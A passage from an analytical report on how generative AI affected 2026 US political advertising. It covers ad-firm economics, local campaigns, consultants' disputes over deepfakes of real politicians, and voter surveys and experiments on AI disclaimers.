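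Ristau closed the agency that December. In early 2026 she told the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections that AI was "a big factor" and that clients had increasingly turned to it for demos (*A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame*). She also blamed steadily falling pay for voice and on-camera work, "severely delayed" payments from vendors, and productions moving abroad, where ad makers could pay less. She gave no rates to show how far pay had fallen.

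These pressures would have added to one another. An agency usually takes a share of its actors' earnings, so its income falls when they get fewer bookings or when each booking pays less. Late payments then leave it short of cash even after its actors have done the work. AI may have helped push pay down, since an actor negotiating a fee for a demo now competes with an AI subscription, but Ristau did not make that connection. Her account supports the claim that AI contributed to the agency's closure, but doesn't establish that the agency would have survived without AI.

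Ristau closed at the end of the slow year, just before the most expensive midterms on record, so her experience isn't evidence of what happened to bookings in 2026. More ads on the air should have meant more final recordings for human narrators, but fully AI-generated spots had also become more common by August, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Election Briefing* (2026), and some of those probably had synthetic narrators. No agent or union seems to have published autumn booking figures that would show which effect was larger.

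Film crews and on-screen actors have a similar complaint. According to NOTUS, Zohran Mamdani criticized Andrew Cuomo's 2025 ad for using AI to replace filmmakers. The ad showed an AI-generated Cuomo driving a subway train. But some AI ads would never have employed a crew or actors, because few clients would have paid to film something like FP1's game show parody.

### How cheap production affects a firm's income

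No political ad firm has published accounts that show how AI changed its income. The reasoning below is based on how firms charge and uses invented figures.

A firm that earns its money from production fees might make 20 spots in an election cycle, charging $20,000 for each and spending $12,000 of that on crew, actors and editing. It would keep $8,000 a spot, or $160,000 in all. If AI cut its costs to $3,000 a spot and the price held, the firm would keep $340,000. But competitors can buy the same software. If they forced the price down to $8,000, the firm would keep $5,000 a spot, or $100,000 in all, and would need to make 32 spots to earn what it did before. Such a firm does best early on, while clients still expect to pay for a film shoot.

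Firms with thin margins have the strongest reason to adopt generative AI first, according to Todd Belt of George Washington University. He told NBC News in March 2026 that a campaign's size mattered less than whether its ad agency had thin margins or a tight deadline (*AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries*).

A firm that earns a commission on airtime is safer at first. Suppose a campaign has $1 million for television and spends $50,000 on production and $950,000 on airtime. At the old standard rate of 15 percent, the commission is $142,500. If AI cuts the production bill to $10,000 and the campaign puts the savings into airtime, the firm earns another $6,000 in commission, even if it makes nothing on production.

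Clients may start to question this firm's commission. A client who knows that an ad took one employee a day might ask to pay only what firms charge for placing ads, which was at most 4 percent in 2004. On $990,000 of airtime, 4 percent is $39,600, nearly $109,000 less than at 15 percent. The firm would then have to persuade the client that its advice was worth the difference.

Free publicity could also reduce commissions. A Republican ad maker told Campaigns & Elections in spring 2026 that the overlooked benefit of AI-made ads was that "the media loves to cover it." News coverage gives a campaign an audience without an airtime purchase, so a firm paid by commission earns nothing from it. But the campaign could use the attention to raise money for more airtime, so the firm wouldn't necessarily earn less overall.

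The third kind of firm uses AI to take on many small clients, as Push Digital said it was doing in 2025. If it charges a state house candidate $2,000 for a spot that takes five hours of an employee's time at $150 an hour, it has $1,250 left, enough for about eight more hours of work. That time has to cover calls with the candidate, fact-checking, legal review and delivery. Faster video generation doesn't shorten the calls, so this business model works only if the firm also standardizes the rest of the service. Push Digital did not say how many such clients it had or whether they were profitable.

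### Larger firms and AI agents

AI agents are well suited to standardizing that service. An agent could take an approved script, produce each version of the ad, check that it states who paid for it, and prepare the files for every station. Someone would first have to connect the agent to the firm's systems and test it. If that took 200 hours, the setup would average four hours per campaign for a firm with 50 campaigns and 40 hours for a firm with five.

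Larger firms were ahead of smaller ones in trying AI agents, according to AAPC's March 2026 survey. Julie Sweet, the association's advocacy director, discussed the results that spring with the Republican strategist Eric Wilson in *The Disclaimer Effect*, an episode of the Campaign Trend Podcast. They talked about why larger firms were pulling ahead and what the gap would mean for small consultancies as the 2028 election approaches.

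Trying an agent is very different from running a business on it, though, and a small consultancy may not need its own system if it can rent a tested one from an outside company. The survey did not cover whether small consultancies lost clients to larger competitors in 2026.

### Layoffs, new services and clients who do it themselves

Phil Vangelakos, Push Digital's managing partner, told Campaigns & Elections in 2025 that AI would "collapse entire firms in this industry." He argued that one communications aide who writes good prompts could replace a whole digital department, which threatened jobs and profits at companies like his. He was promoting his own firm's AI services, so he had a reason to make competitors' hesitation sound dangerous.

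By early December 2026, the press had apparently not identified any political ad firm that closed, laid off staff or cut its prices because of AI. That is weak evidence that none did, because private firms rarely announce such things and may give a discount that only one client sees. Record spending would also have kept firms busy in 2026 even if each ad took less labor. An off-year such as 2027 will be a better test, although layoffs then could also reflect the drop in work that follows every general election.

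The Democratic firm Publitics moved its political work into a new brand, Flashpoint Strategies, built around its own AI platform for refining ads and choosing where to run them. In an undated Campaigns & Elections interview, *How One Ad Maker is Thinking About AI and Campaign Creative*, Henry de Koninck, who heads the practice, said that without a skilled operator the output was "at best pedestrian." He expected the ad maker's judgment to remain decisive because AI can produce a lot of material, only some of it worth airing. His firm has an interest in saying so because it sells that judgment, but his view also fits the work that remained at FP1 after AI replaced filming.

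Some campaigns made ads without hiring an ad maker. In the spring of 2024, the progressive startup BattlegroundAI began helping state and local candidates use AI to write video scripts and digital ads, according to Digiday. Later that year its cofounder, Maya Hutchinson, said the number of clients had quadrupled since the summer. Digiday also reported that the startup opened a store for templates designed by political agencies, including Adapt Digital and Uplift Campaigns. Agencies can use the store to reach campaigns too small to hire them, but their earnings from it are not public.

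Large clients can bring work in-house too. The National Republican Senatorial Committee's spokesperson told NOTUS in 2025 that AI "maximizes that same operative's abilities," which suggests the committee's own staff were making some of its content. Losing this work could matter more to media firms than losing a few county candidates, because a national committee orders many ads.

AI skills also gave some younger employees more influence. When Trent Wisecup became FP1's creative director in 2025, he said he was relying heavily on younger colleagues who were "really sophisticated with AI," according to Campaigns & Elections. A year later, he wrote that he would never again plan the messages for a big campaign without first trying them on simulated voters. Research firms could also lose work if other ad makers replace real focus groups with simulated voters, but Wisecup did not say he had stopped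 paying for focus groups.

### Disagreements over imitating real people

Consultants also disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable, and the hardest cases involve a real person's face or voice. At the Reed Awards, an industry event in Charleston, South Carolina, in early 2026, a panel of Democrats discussed a Republican senatorial committee video in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, spoke a quotation he had given to a news outlet. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* reports that Reed Elman of HGCreative called this kind of ad a "deep-not-so-fake" and predicted more of them. In March the same committee released another, its video of James Talarico reading his old posts.

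Nicolas Magalhaes of SBDigital objected that Schumer had not given permission. By that standard, an ad for the mortgage company Fannie Mae with a cloned Trump voice was acceptable, because the administration had agreed to it. Magalhaes acknowledged that campaigns have always clipped and rearranged what opponents say, but in those ads, he said, "at least they actually spoke those words." An ad maker working from a printed quotation has to invent the tone and facial expression, and can make a mild remark sound callous without changing a word. A defender of the Schumer video could still argue that a misleading clip of real footage may deceive viewers more than an accurate quotation in a synthetic voice.

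Megan Sullivan of GtP Media thought the words "AI GENERATED" in the corner of the Schumer video were not enough. She argued that sponsors wouldn't make such videos if they had to label them properly. Dozens of later AI-made ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list carried disclaimers, which counts against her prediction. But many of those labels may have been as small as the one she criticized, so the effect of a prominent label is still uncertain.

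Wisecup, a Republican, called AI "a parody tool" and said it could work if the ad maker was open about it and viewers could tell it was a joke. Mark Jablonowski of the Democratic advertising firm DSPolitical was stricter, at least in principle. He told NBC News that it was "a big issue" to be deceitful or to show "something that never existed." Taken literally, that standard would rule out even FP1's imaginary game show, which hardly anyone could mistake for a real one.

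The anonymous Republican ad maker who valued press attention was more permissive. Campaigns & Elections cited a fall 2025 video from Representative Mike Collins's campaign, in which a synthetic Senator Jon Ossoff said things he had never said. Some Republicans criticized the video, but it got national coverage. The ad maker said a little-known candidate for a state legislature could use that kind of attention, but advised care about what to publish.

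Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology told NOTUS in 2025 that consultants expected more pressure to use AI aggressively, and that the wish to stay competitive might lead campaigns "to push boundaries." Wisecup and Valentina Perez of the firm GMMB took part in Campaigns & Elections' online briefing on August 12, 2026, where a main topic was the risk of generating a candidate's likeness. Many media strategists expected the use of fully AI-generated spots to accelerate in the fall.

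Consultants had not agreed on disclosure either. In the May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, only 12 percent, or about eight people, said they always told voters when they used AI in material voters would see, according to Campaigns & Elections. Another 31 percent never did or had not decided. Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organizers, suspected that campaigns kept quiet because they feared the label would change how voters felt about the message and the candidate. After heavy Republican losses in November, Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

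## Small and local campaigns

Cheap production may cost some consulting firms their fees, but it could also help candidates who could never afford them. Supporters of AI often claim that it makes competition between rich and poor campaigns more equal. Some mean that local candidates can now afford professional help, and others that they can now afford television ads. On cost alone, the television claim holds up for candidates with moderate budgets and small districts. But the documented local uses of AI are mostly photographs, songs and social media videos, and nobody has shown that more local candidates advertised on television in 2026.

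Eric Wilson, who runs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, told Campaigns & Elections in 2025 that he expected AI to make consultants' services more accessible to down-ballot candidates and to professionalize their campaigns. Targeting voters and analyzing data take up much of a consultant's time, so a firm that automates those tasks could charge prices a school board candidate can afford. Push Digital's managing partner gave the same reason for taking on state house clients.

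David Naffis wrote in his Campaigns & Elections column that a candidate for a competitive state assembly seat with a total budget of $200,000 often couldn't justify the cost of producing two television spots. Entry-level production now costs hundreds of dollars, and campaigns can buy ads for small audiences on connected TV, so Naffis thinks such a candidate can afford to advertise steadily on streaming services for the first time. His company, Adwave, earns money when local candidates advertise on television, and he names no candidate who did.

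Mark Meckler went further, telling the Davis Vanguard in March 2026 that "a wave of candidates without big funding" would win primaries. The same article cites a Washington Post report on 20 candidates in Texas and North Carolina whose primary campaigns received money connected to the AI industry, only one of whom lost. That result doesn't support Meckler's prediction, but it also doesn't prove that money decided those races, because donors often back likely winners.

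### What the saving is worth on a small budget

The AI-made ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list averaged about $620,000 each in airtime. If a conventional spot costs $25,000, the middle of the range Push Digital gave, and AI removes nearly all of that cost, the saving would equal about 4 percent of the airtime cost. For Naffis's assembly candidate, two conventional spots at that price would cost $50,000, a quarter of the campaign's budget.

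Production may take less than a quarter of a small campaign's budget. WinSenate's median production payment in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign was about $12,200, and at that price two spots would take 12 percent of a $200,000 budget. A local videographer might charge even less. Production still takes a larger share of small campaigns' budgets, because a 30-second ad costs about as much to film for a county race as for a statewide one.

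The candidate's opponents can use the same software. Suppose the assembly candidate faces a rival with $1 million, and each makes two spots with AI at $750 apiece.

| | Candidate with $200,000 | Candidate with $1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after two filmed spots | $150,000 | $950,000 | 6.3 to 1 |
| Left after two AI-made spots | $198,500 | $998,500 | 5.0 to 1 |

AI narrows the gap in what rival candidates have left to spend after making their ads, but only down to the ratio between their budgets. Even if production were free, a candidate with $1 million would have five times as much to spend on everything else as one with $200,000. The difference stays at $800,000 as long as both pay the same for production. The poorer candidate gains more if the rival keeps paying for film crews, which could happen for a while but is unlikely to last.

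The table also assumes that both candidates would have made television ads anyway. The candidate Naffis describes would not have, so AI did not reduce that candidate's production costs. It made television possible, but as an extra expense of $1,500 plus airtime, which has to come out of spending on mail, signs or canvassing. The switch is worthwhile only if television wins more votes per dollar than the spending it replaces, and Naffis doesn't compare them.

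### Airtime still costs money

At the hypothetical CTV price of $30 per thousand views, $3,000 buys 100,000 views. With those, a county candidate can show an ad 20 times to each of 5,000 households or once to each of 100,000. Most viewers who see the ad only once will probably forget it.

Naffis says the common mistake is a budget too small for the area it has to cover. He advises first-time advertisers to start with a narrow audience and introduce the candidate before arguing about issues. This advice is easier to follow in a county race than in a race for Congress. A congressional district has roughly 300,000 households, and reaching half of them ten times would cost $45,000, no matter how little the candidate paid to make the ad. Cheap production therefore most helps candidates who can afford some airtime and whose districts are small enough for that airtime to matter.

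Many local candidates have far less than $200,000. Lindsay Krug, a school board member, was one of three Republicans in a primary for a state House seat in Adams County, Pennsylvania. By March 2026 she had spent about $1,000, and signs were her biggest expense, according to *Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks* (Huangpu, 2026). That $1,000 would have bought about 33,000 views on CTV.

Krug used AI to generate her campaign photograph, which spared her what she called a costly photo shoot. One picture was unlikely to decide a three-way primary, so her case is evidence of savings but not of any effect on votes. Spotlight PA, the news organization that interviewed her, found several other legislative candidates in the state who appeared to have used AI to generate basic images.

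### Candidates who used AI to present themselves

Candidates in Washington, D.C., used AI in many ways before the city's primary on June 16, 2026. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* describes several examples, most of them positive material about the candidates themselves. Jackie Reyes Yanes, who was running for the city council, played a Latin-inflected pop song about her life at her events. Oye Owolewa, a candidate for an at-large council seat, appeared to have used AI in a video of bobbleheads of himself bouncing around a park. People who called the campaign of Vincent Orange, a candidate for mayor, could ask about his priorities and hear AI-generated answers in his voice.

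Dwight Davis, another at-large candidate, used AI to make a beat in the style of go-go, Washington's local funk music, and planned to play it from a truck touring the city. He said he had contacted some local bands and heard nothing back, but acknowledged that one of them had missed out on the work. "Campaigns sometimes have to move so fast," he said. The 51st reports that AI let several candidates make material much more cheaply and quickly than usual, but gives no prices.

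Other candidates in the same races limited their use of AI despite the savings. Aparna Raj used only a translation tool and said she avoided generative AI so that voters would know they could trust her. Janeese Lewis George's campaign for mayor used AI for tasks such as finding duplicate records but kept it out of writing and decisions.

Candidates may also have no say in whether ads supporting them use AI. A group affiliated with sports betting companies mailed flyers supporting Doni Crawford in a special election for an at-large seat. The flyers' AI-generated cartoon showed Crawford running a race past a crowd that included a detached hand with six fingers, and it got the city's flag wrong. Crawford's campaign declined to comment.

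A 2024 state House race illustrates what a local candidate might gain from AI. A candidate named Cook was challenging Representative Steven Sainz, a Republican. According to ABC 17 News' *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns*, Cook's website carried AI-written articles, pictures of smiling community members who did not exist, and podcast episodes in a cloned version of his own voice. Cook said he checked everything before publication, and that the time and money he saved let him attend more events and knock on more doors. He and his wife had visited 4,500 homes, but he did not say how many they would have reached without AI. Sainz said that Cook "hides behind what amounts to a robot."

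AI can also enhance an endorser's weakened voice for a positive ad, which a bigger budget could not do. Jesse Jackson Jr., who was running for his old congressional seat in Illinois, released an ad with an endorsement from former Representative Bobby Rush. Cancer had weakened Rush's vocal cords, and the ad used an AI-enhanced version of his voice, according to Glueck's *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. Candidates for any office, including local ones, could use the same method.

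In *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that by mid-September many candidates were using AI both to improve their own image and to make opponents look bad. The Wesleyan Media Project's list probably misses many of the positive uses, which are harder to spot.

### Attack videos in local politics

In February 2026, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, released three AI-made ads attacking the state's new Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes one that mixed footage of her response to President Trump's State of the Union address with generated scenes in which she seems to say she is working hard to bring in "commie socialist Marxism" and gun grabs.

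The committee posted another fake video on X on February 23. An AI tool had animated only two still portraits of Spanberger from 2023 to make it, according to Thompson (2026), in *Republican Committee Published Fake AI Campaign Video Of Democratic Virginia Governor*. The synthetic governor smiles sinisterly and promises never to take anyone's guns. The committee did not answer Reuters' request for comment, and how much it spent is unknown.

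Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told Reuters that AI was cheap and accessible enough for down-ballot candidates and local political groups to use. The Loudoun ads are an example of such use, but they provide little evidence about whether AI helps local candidates win. Spanberger had taken office in January and was not on the ballot in 2026, so there is no election result by which to judge the ads.

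In the 2025 school board race in South-Western City Schools, a district in the suburbs of Columbus, Ohio, three candidates with Republican support, including the board's president, Chris Boso, ran as a slate against three with Democratic support. One week before the vote, Boso's slate posted a video on its Facebook page that used AI to animate photographs of its opponents. WOSU's *AI-generated video sparks concerns in contentious South Western City Schools' election* (2025) reports that the animated candidates say they don't stand for the Pledge of Allegiance, want teachers to get a million-percent raise and need the votes of "crazy libs."

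Boso pointed out that the video included a disclosure that it was AI-generated, and said he and his allies had not meant it to be hateful. Kelly Dillon, one of the women it portrayed, called it defamation and did not rule out a lawsuit. She said she always stood for the pledge, and she challenged Boso's side to show otherwise.

Dillon and her two allies won all three seats (Shillcock, 2025, *Dillon, Alkire and Peterson win election for three seats*). The result changed control of the board. Before the election, four of its five members had run with the county Republican Party's endorsement, and afterward three had the Democrats' endorsement (Ballotpedia, *South Western City Schools, Ohio, elections (2025)*).

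Boso's slate may have been losing anyway, so the election result doesn't show whether the Facebook video helped or hurt it. The Buckeye Flame's *Culture warriors* (2025) reports that voters removed social conservatives from school boards in at least five Ohio cities that year. The teachers' union and the Democratic slate had also criticized the district for paying its attorney, a former Republican candidate, a retainer of $9,000 a month.

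The race is also a poor example of AI replacing money, because the county Republican Party and state Republican leaders had given Boso's slate more than $15,000 in total. The Ohio Republican Party also sent mailers with the same accusations as the video, so the slate had professional help in spreading its message.

A local campaign can reuse public footage to make an AI attack video, as Kat Wall's did against Representative Angelia Orr in a Republican primary for the Texas House. The Texas Tribune found that Orr's clothes and surroundings in the video closely resemble those in an interview she gave to a Waco newspaper four years earlier. Her lips don't match the synthetic voice, and her teeth are a different shape. A spokesperson for Wall said the campaign used AI only for points it could document and cited its sources so that viewers could check them. The Tribune gives no cost for the video,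 and its review focused on high-profile offices, so it can't show how common such videos were in legislative races.

Local use of AI continued into the last days of the campaign. In January, Massachusetts Republican gubernatorial candidate Brian Shortsleeve posted a social media ad in which an obviously artificial Governor Maura Healey criticizes her own record (Deehan, 2026, *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races*). On October 30, *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections* (Lehman, 2026) reported that several candidates for governor and the Legislature in the state were using AI-generated video, audio and photographs.

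Hardly any of this material needed television airtime. Wall's video was on YouTube, the Ohio slate's was on Facebook, and the D.C. candidates used a phone line, a truck and their own events. These campaigns got material they might not otherwise have had, but they are weak support for Naffis's claim, which is about television.

### Publicity as a substitute for airtime

A campaign that can't afford airtime can still hope for news coverage. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in a 2025 essay on Schneier's website that AI would make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, partly because it could draw news coverage to an overlooked race. In October 2024, two long-shot opponents of Representative Don Beyer of Virginia debated an AI version of him after he declined to take part.

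Such stunts have a poor electoral record. Jackson and Harper describe four campaigns from the 2024 cycle that put AI in front of voters. Three presidential campaigns used chatbot avatars of the candidate, and one campaign in Pennsylvania used a fully synthetic robocaller. All four got wide media coverage, but none succeeded. Jason Palmer is a partial exception. According to Schneier and Sanders, he made heavy use of AI avatars and beat Joe Biden in the very small American Samoa primary.

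Long-shot candidates usually lose, with or without AI, so these defeats don't show that the publicity was worthless. But the campaigns got much of their coverage for being the first to try something. A state house candidate who posted an AI video in October 2026, after such ads had run in 34 states, could not count on the same attention.

### What local candidates say they lack

The best evidence on what small campaigns need is the *Survey of 2024 State & Local Candidates* from the Pipeline Fund, a group that supports progressive candidates. Hart Research, a polling firm, surveyed 906 progressives who ran in 2024, mainly for state and local office. Forty-nine percent said they had only some, very little or none of what they needed for their campaigns, as did 58 percent of first-time candidates. Of all respondents, 58 percent had no paid staff and another 15 percent had only one paid employee.

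These figures support Wilson's view that many local candidates want professional help and don't get it. Respondents said they would welcome experienced managers and staff. But the sample is not representative. The names came from BallotReady, an election information company, and from organizations that had worked with the candidates, and the researchers did not weight the answers. The lists probably missed more of the candidates who had no help from any organization, so the true shortage may be worse. The survey also covered only progressives, while Republicans have made most of the AI ads that researchers have found.

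Candidates most often needed help with volunteers and fundraising. Sixty-two percent valued help mobilizing volunteers, but only 37 percent got it from outside organizations. Fifty-five percent needed help raising money from others, and 23 percent got it. A cheap television ad doesn't meet either need, although a good one might bring in some donations.

AI can help a little with fundraising. The Democratic consultant Mike Nellis told Digiday about a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose campaign had just one volunteer and used Quiller, an AI writing tool, to spend less time on fundraising emails. But a campaign still needs a list of people willing to give. A candidate with no staff also has to learn the software, check the output and find out which label the state requires, while running for office and often holding another job.

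### Whether local campaigns used AI first

A 2024 report from the University of Texas at Austin found that local campaigns were more likely than national ones to use generative AI. National and statewide campaigns took fewer chances because they had more to lose from a public failure. The finding, which Campaigns & Elections quotes, is now a standard argument that AI favors small campaigns.

*Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with people in the field between January and April 2024, not on a count of campaigns. *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the 21 interviewees, who included 12 consultants, three sellers of AI tools and one candidate. Consultants know what their own clients do, but they see little of the local candidates who don't hire consultants.

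The finding is also more than two years old. By the spring of 2026 the Republican Party's Senate committee had released deepfakes of Chuck Schumer and James Talarico, so not all of the largest campaigns were still holding back from using AI. Local campaigns may still have used chatbots more for emails or policy statements, but no survey has compared the two groups since.

One Democratic consultant told Campaigns & Elections anonymously about exploring ways to test AI in down-ballot races before offering it to federal clients. Local candidates would get a service they might not otherwise be able to afford, but they would also bear the consequences if it went wrong.

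The Texas researchers warned that many small campaigns lacked the money and knowledge to take full advantage of AI. In Tech Policy Press, political consultants also attributed slow adoption to the temporary nature of campaigns, which have no permanent staff or system for continuous training. A national committee can keep its AI specialists between elections, while a school board candidate has to start again with whoever volunteers.

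### Fakes that nobody checks

The Texas report also warned that AI-generated misinformation was more likely to go unnoticed in down-ballot races than in contests between prominent politicians. Local candidates often lack the staff or expertise to fight a falsehood once it spreads (Fortune, June 2024).

The fakes in Virginia and Ohio both got prompt attention, but each had a target who was not a typical local candidate. Spanberger is a governor, and a fact-checking site would have had less reason to examine a fake video of a county supervisor. The Ohio video's targets included Dillon, an expert on cyberbullying who teaches media studies at Wittenberg University and was soon using the video in her classes. Few school board candidates are so well prepared to answer a deepfake. Published cases can't show how often local fakes escape notice, because they include only fakes that someone noticed.

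If the warning is right, cheap AI can hurt small campaigns as well as help them. With $1,000, a candidate can make a respectable photograph or a damaging fake of an opponent. The fake may achieve more for the money, since the opponent needs time, contacts in the local press and perhaps a lawyer to answer it.

### No count of local candidates on television

Naffis predicted that lower costs would bring more local candidates to television. No published data show whether that happened in 2026. AdImpact's figure of about $3.02 billion for down-ballot races does not show how many candidates advertised, and spending can rise because the same candidates and outside groups buy more airtime.

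Research on AI in elections has had this problem for years. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) blamed limited data, gaps in research and poor disclosure in political ads. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) worked with AAPC to build the AI Political Archive to collect better evidence. The researchers specifically wanted material from down-ballot races, where some people expected AI to have more effect, good or bad. Ads that reach the archive through consultants will not include the work of candidates like Krug, who made her own picture.

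A researcher with access to AdImpact's records could test Naffis's prediction by comparing the share of state legislative candidates who bought any television or CTV ads in the same states in 2022 and 2026. If Naffis is right, the share should have grown most among candidates with small budgets. The researcher would also need to know how those candidates made their ads, because CTV's small minimum purchases could have brought some of them to television with a spot filmed on a phone.

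## How voters respond to AI-made ads

Nearly all voters polled in 2026 objected to fabricated videos of opponents, and many also disliked less obvious uses of AI in campaigns. Experiments suggest that such a video can worsen viewers' opinion of the person in it, even when they know it is fake. Other experiments have found that an AI disclaimer can make people trust an ad or its sponsor less. But none of this research measured votes in the 2026 election, so it is unclear whether the cheaper and more numerous ads worked.

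### What voters told pollsters

In October 2026 the AAPC Foundation released a survey of 1,568 likely voters. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports how many called each use of AI unacceptable, with and without a disclosure notice.

| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable if undisclosed | Unacceptable if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
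| Voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Writing fundraising emails and texts | 51% | 46% |

Disclosure changed these figures by only two to five points. Unfamiliarity with AI is not the main reason for the objections, since 61 percent of respondents used AI tools at least a few times a month. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told Greenwood that even heavy users did not want campaigns to deceive people with AI.

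The 95 percent figure covers invented words, so it fits the song that Citizens for Sanity made James Talarico appear to sing better than it fits the Republican senatorial committee's ad, in which a synthetic Talarico read posts he had really written. Some people who reject the song might accept the reading, as nearly half of AAPC's own members did if the ad disclosed the AI.

Voters were much more tolerant of AI as an office tool, but how much more depends on the question asked. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 campaign tasks. Deepfakes attacking an opponent worried 72 percent of those who rated them. AI writing worried 63 percent, harmless deepfakes 56 percent and using AI to allocate resources 50 percent. The gap between deepfake attacks and AI writing was 9 points, compared with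 44 points between the video and the fundraising emails in the AAPC Foundation's survey. Much of the difference may arise because people can be uneasy about a practice and still find it acceptable.

Generated scenery, such as a street or a factory floor, is a middle case between using AI to write an email and using it to fake an opponent. The closest evidence on how voters respond to it comes from commercial advertising. In a 2026 poll by Gallup and Bentley University, consumers seemed willing to accept AI as a creative tool but were less comfortable when it replaced people's images and voices. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents disapproved of using AI to create people or voices in ads. If the same holds in politics, an AI-generated narrator would bother voters more than AI-generated scenery.

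Some voters say they would punish a campaign for even ordinary uses of AI. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in May how they would react if they learned a campaign had used AI to write websites, advertising materials and scripts for canvassers. About 45 percent said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 44 percent said it would make no difference and 11 percent said they would be more likely. These answers are weak evidence of how many votes a campaign would lose, because many of the 45 percent may have been opponents already and people are poor at predicting how one fact about a campaign will affect their choice.

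In a Marist University poll in March, 85 percent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne. *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026) reports that in a September survey by Catawba College and YouGov, 85 percent of respondents favored requiring labels on such content. The same share favored making it illegal to distribute AI material that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something.

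By mid-October, 43 percent of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Because the figure relies on voters' own judgment, it leaves out people who never realized they were fooled and includes people who mistook a real ad for a fake. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower.

Few voters were likely to check an ad with a chatbot. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* cites a poll of 1,010 likely voters by the Rainey Center, a policy research group, in which 9 percent had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Among those who had used AI for political information or might do so, 43 percent named fact-checking as a purpose.

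### What a disclaimer does to an ad

Although voters want labels, they seem to think less of ads that carry them. For a 2026 study, the AAPC Foundation and a bipartisan group of practitioners made a mock ad in which a candidate for mayor promoted himself and criticized his opponent. One version was conventional, and the other used the same script with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI. Different groups of viewers saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence," and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

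Approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as the AI disclaimer appeared, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Viewers then paid more attention to the ad but also examined it more critically. The disclaimer reduced trust even in the version of the ad made without AI. Larger type reduced trust measurably, while many viewers didn't notice the smaller type. People who knew more about technology were less likely to report losing trust.

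Because the label also hurt the conventional ad, the loss of trust can't have come entirely from flaws in the synthetic footage. The size of the loss is harder to judge because the Campaigns & Elections account omits the number of viewers and how many points approval fell. The label's wording may also have contributed, since "manipulated" sounds like an accusation. California's required label says "substantially altered" instead.

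AAPC has an interest in the result because its members have to put these labels on their work, and Sweet presented the study as a warning to policymakers. But an experiment published by New York University's Center on Technology Policy in 2024 points the same way. It predates the AAPC Foundation's study, which the Campaign Trend Podcast called the first empirical research on how AI disclosures in political ads affect trust.

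In that experiment, about a thousand people watched ads for fictional candidates, some with an AI disclaimer and some without. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that the disclaimers lowered trust in the candidate who ran the ad, and that in attack ads they hurt the attacker more than the target. Scott Brennen, who led the work, discussed the risk to sponsors in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Viewers had no earlier opinion of the candidates, so a label could affect their judgment more easily than in a race between two well-known politicians.

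Labels on written policy arguments seem to do much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, each supporting one of four policy proposals. About 1,500 Americans took part, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. Each participant read one message. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. The AI label changed support for the policy by an estimated 0.11 compared with no label. The p-value was 0.91, meaning that if the label had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about nine times in ten.

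Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that people were more open to opposing views when they believed an AI had written the argument, because they saw it as more objective.

These results are compatible with the ad experiments. A reader can judge an argument about social media liability without knowing who wrote it, but someone watching an ad relies on the pictures and voice as evidence of what a candidate is like, and a label gives them reason to doubt it. An "expert AI model" also sounds more respectable than a manipulated ad. The text studies are therefore a poor guide to how a label affects a television ad.

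Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because labeling an ad reduces voters' trust. A sponsor that hides its use of AI may avoid that loss, at least until a reporter notices. Most of the ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list had no label.

### Fakes that influence people who know they are fake

A disclaimer can lower trust in an ad without undoing the damage to its target. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a 60-second video in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake. A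 control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

In the first experiment, 53 percent of those who read the warning still judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video, compared with 12 percent of the control group. The average difference in judgments of guilt was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Participants who saw the fake also rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable for public office. Of the 52 who said they believed the video was fake, 28 still relied on it to find him guilty.

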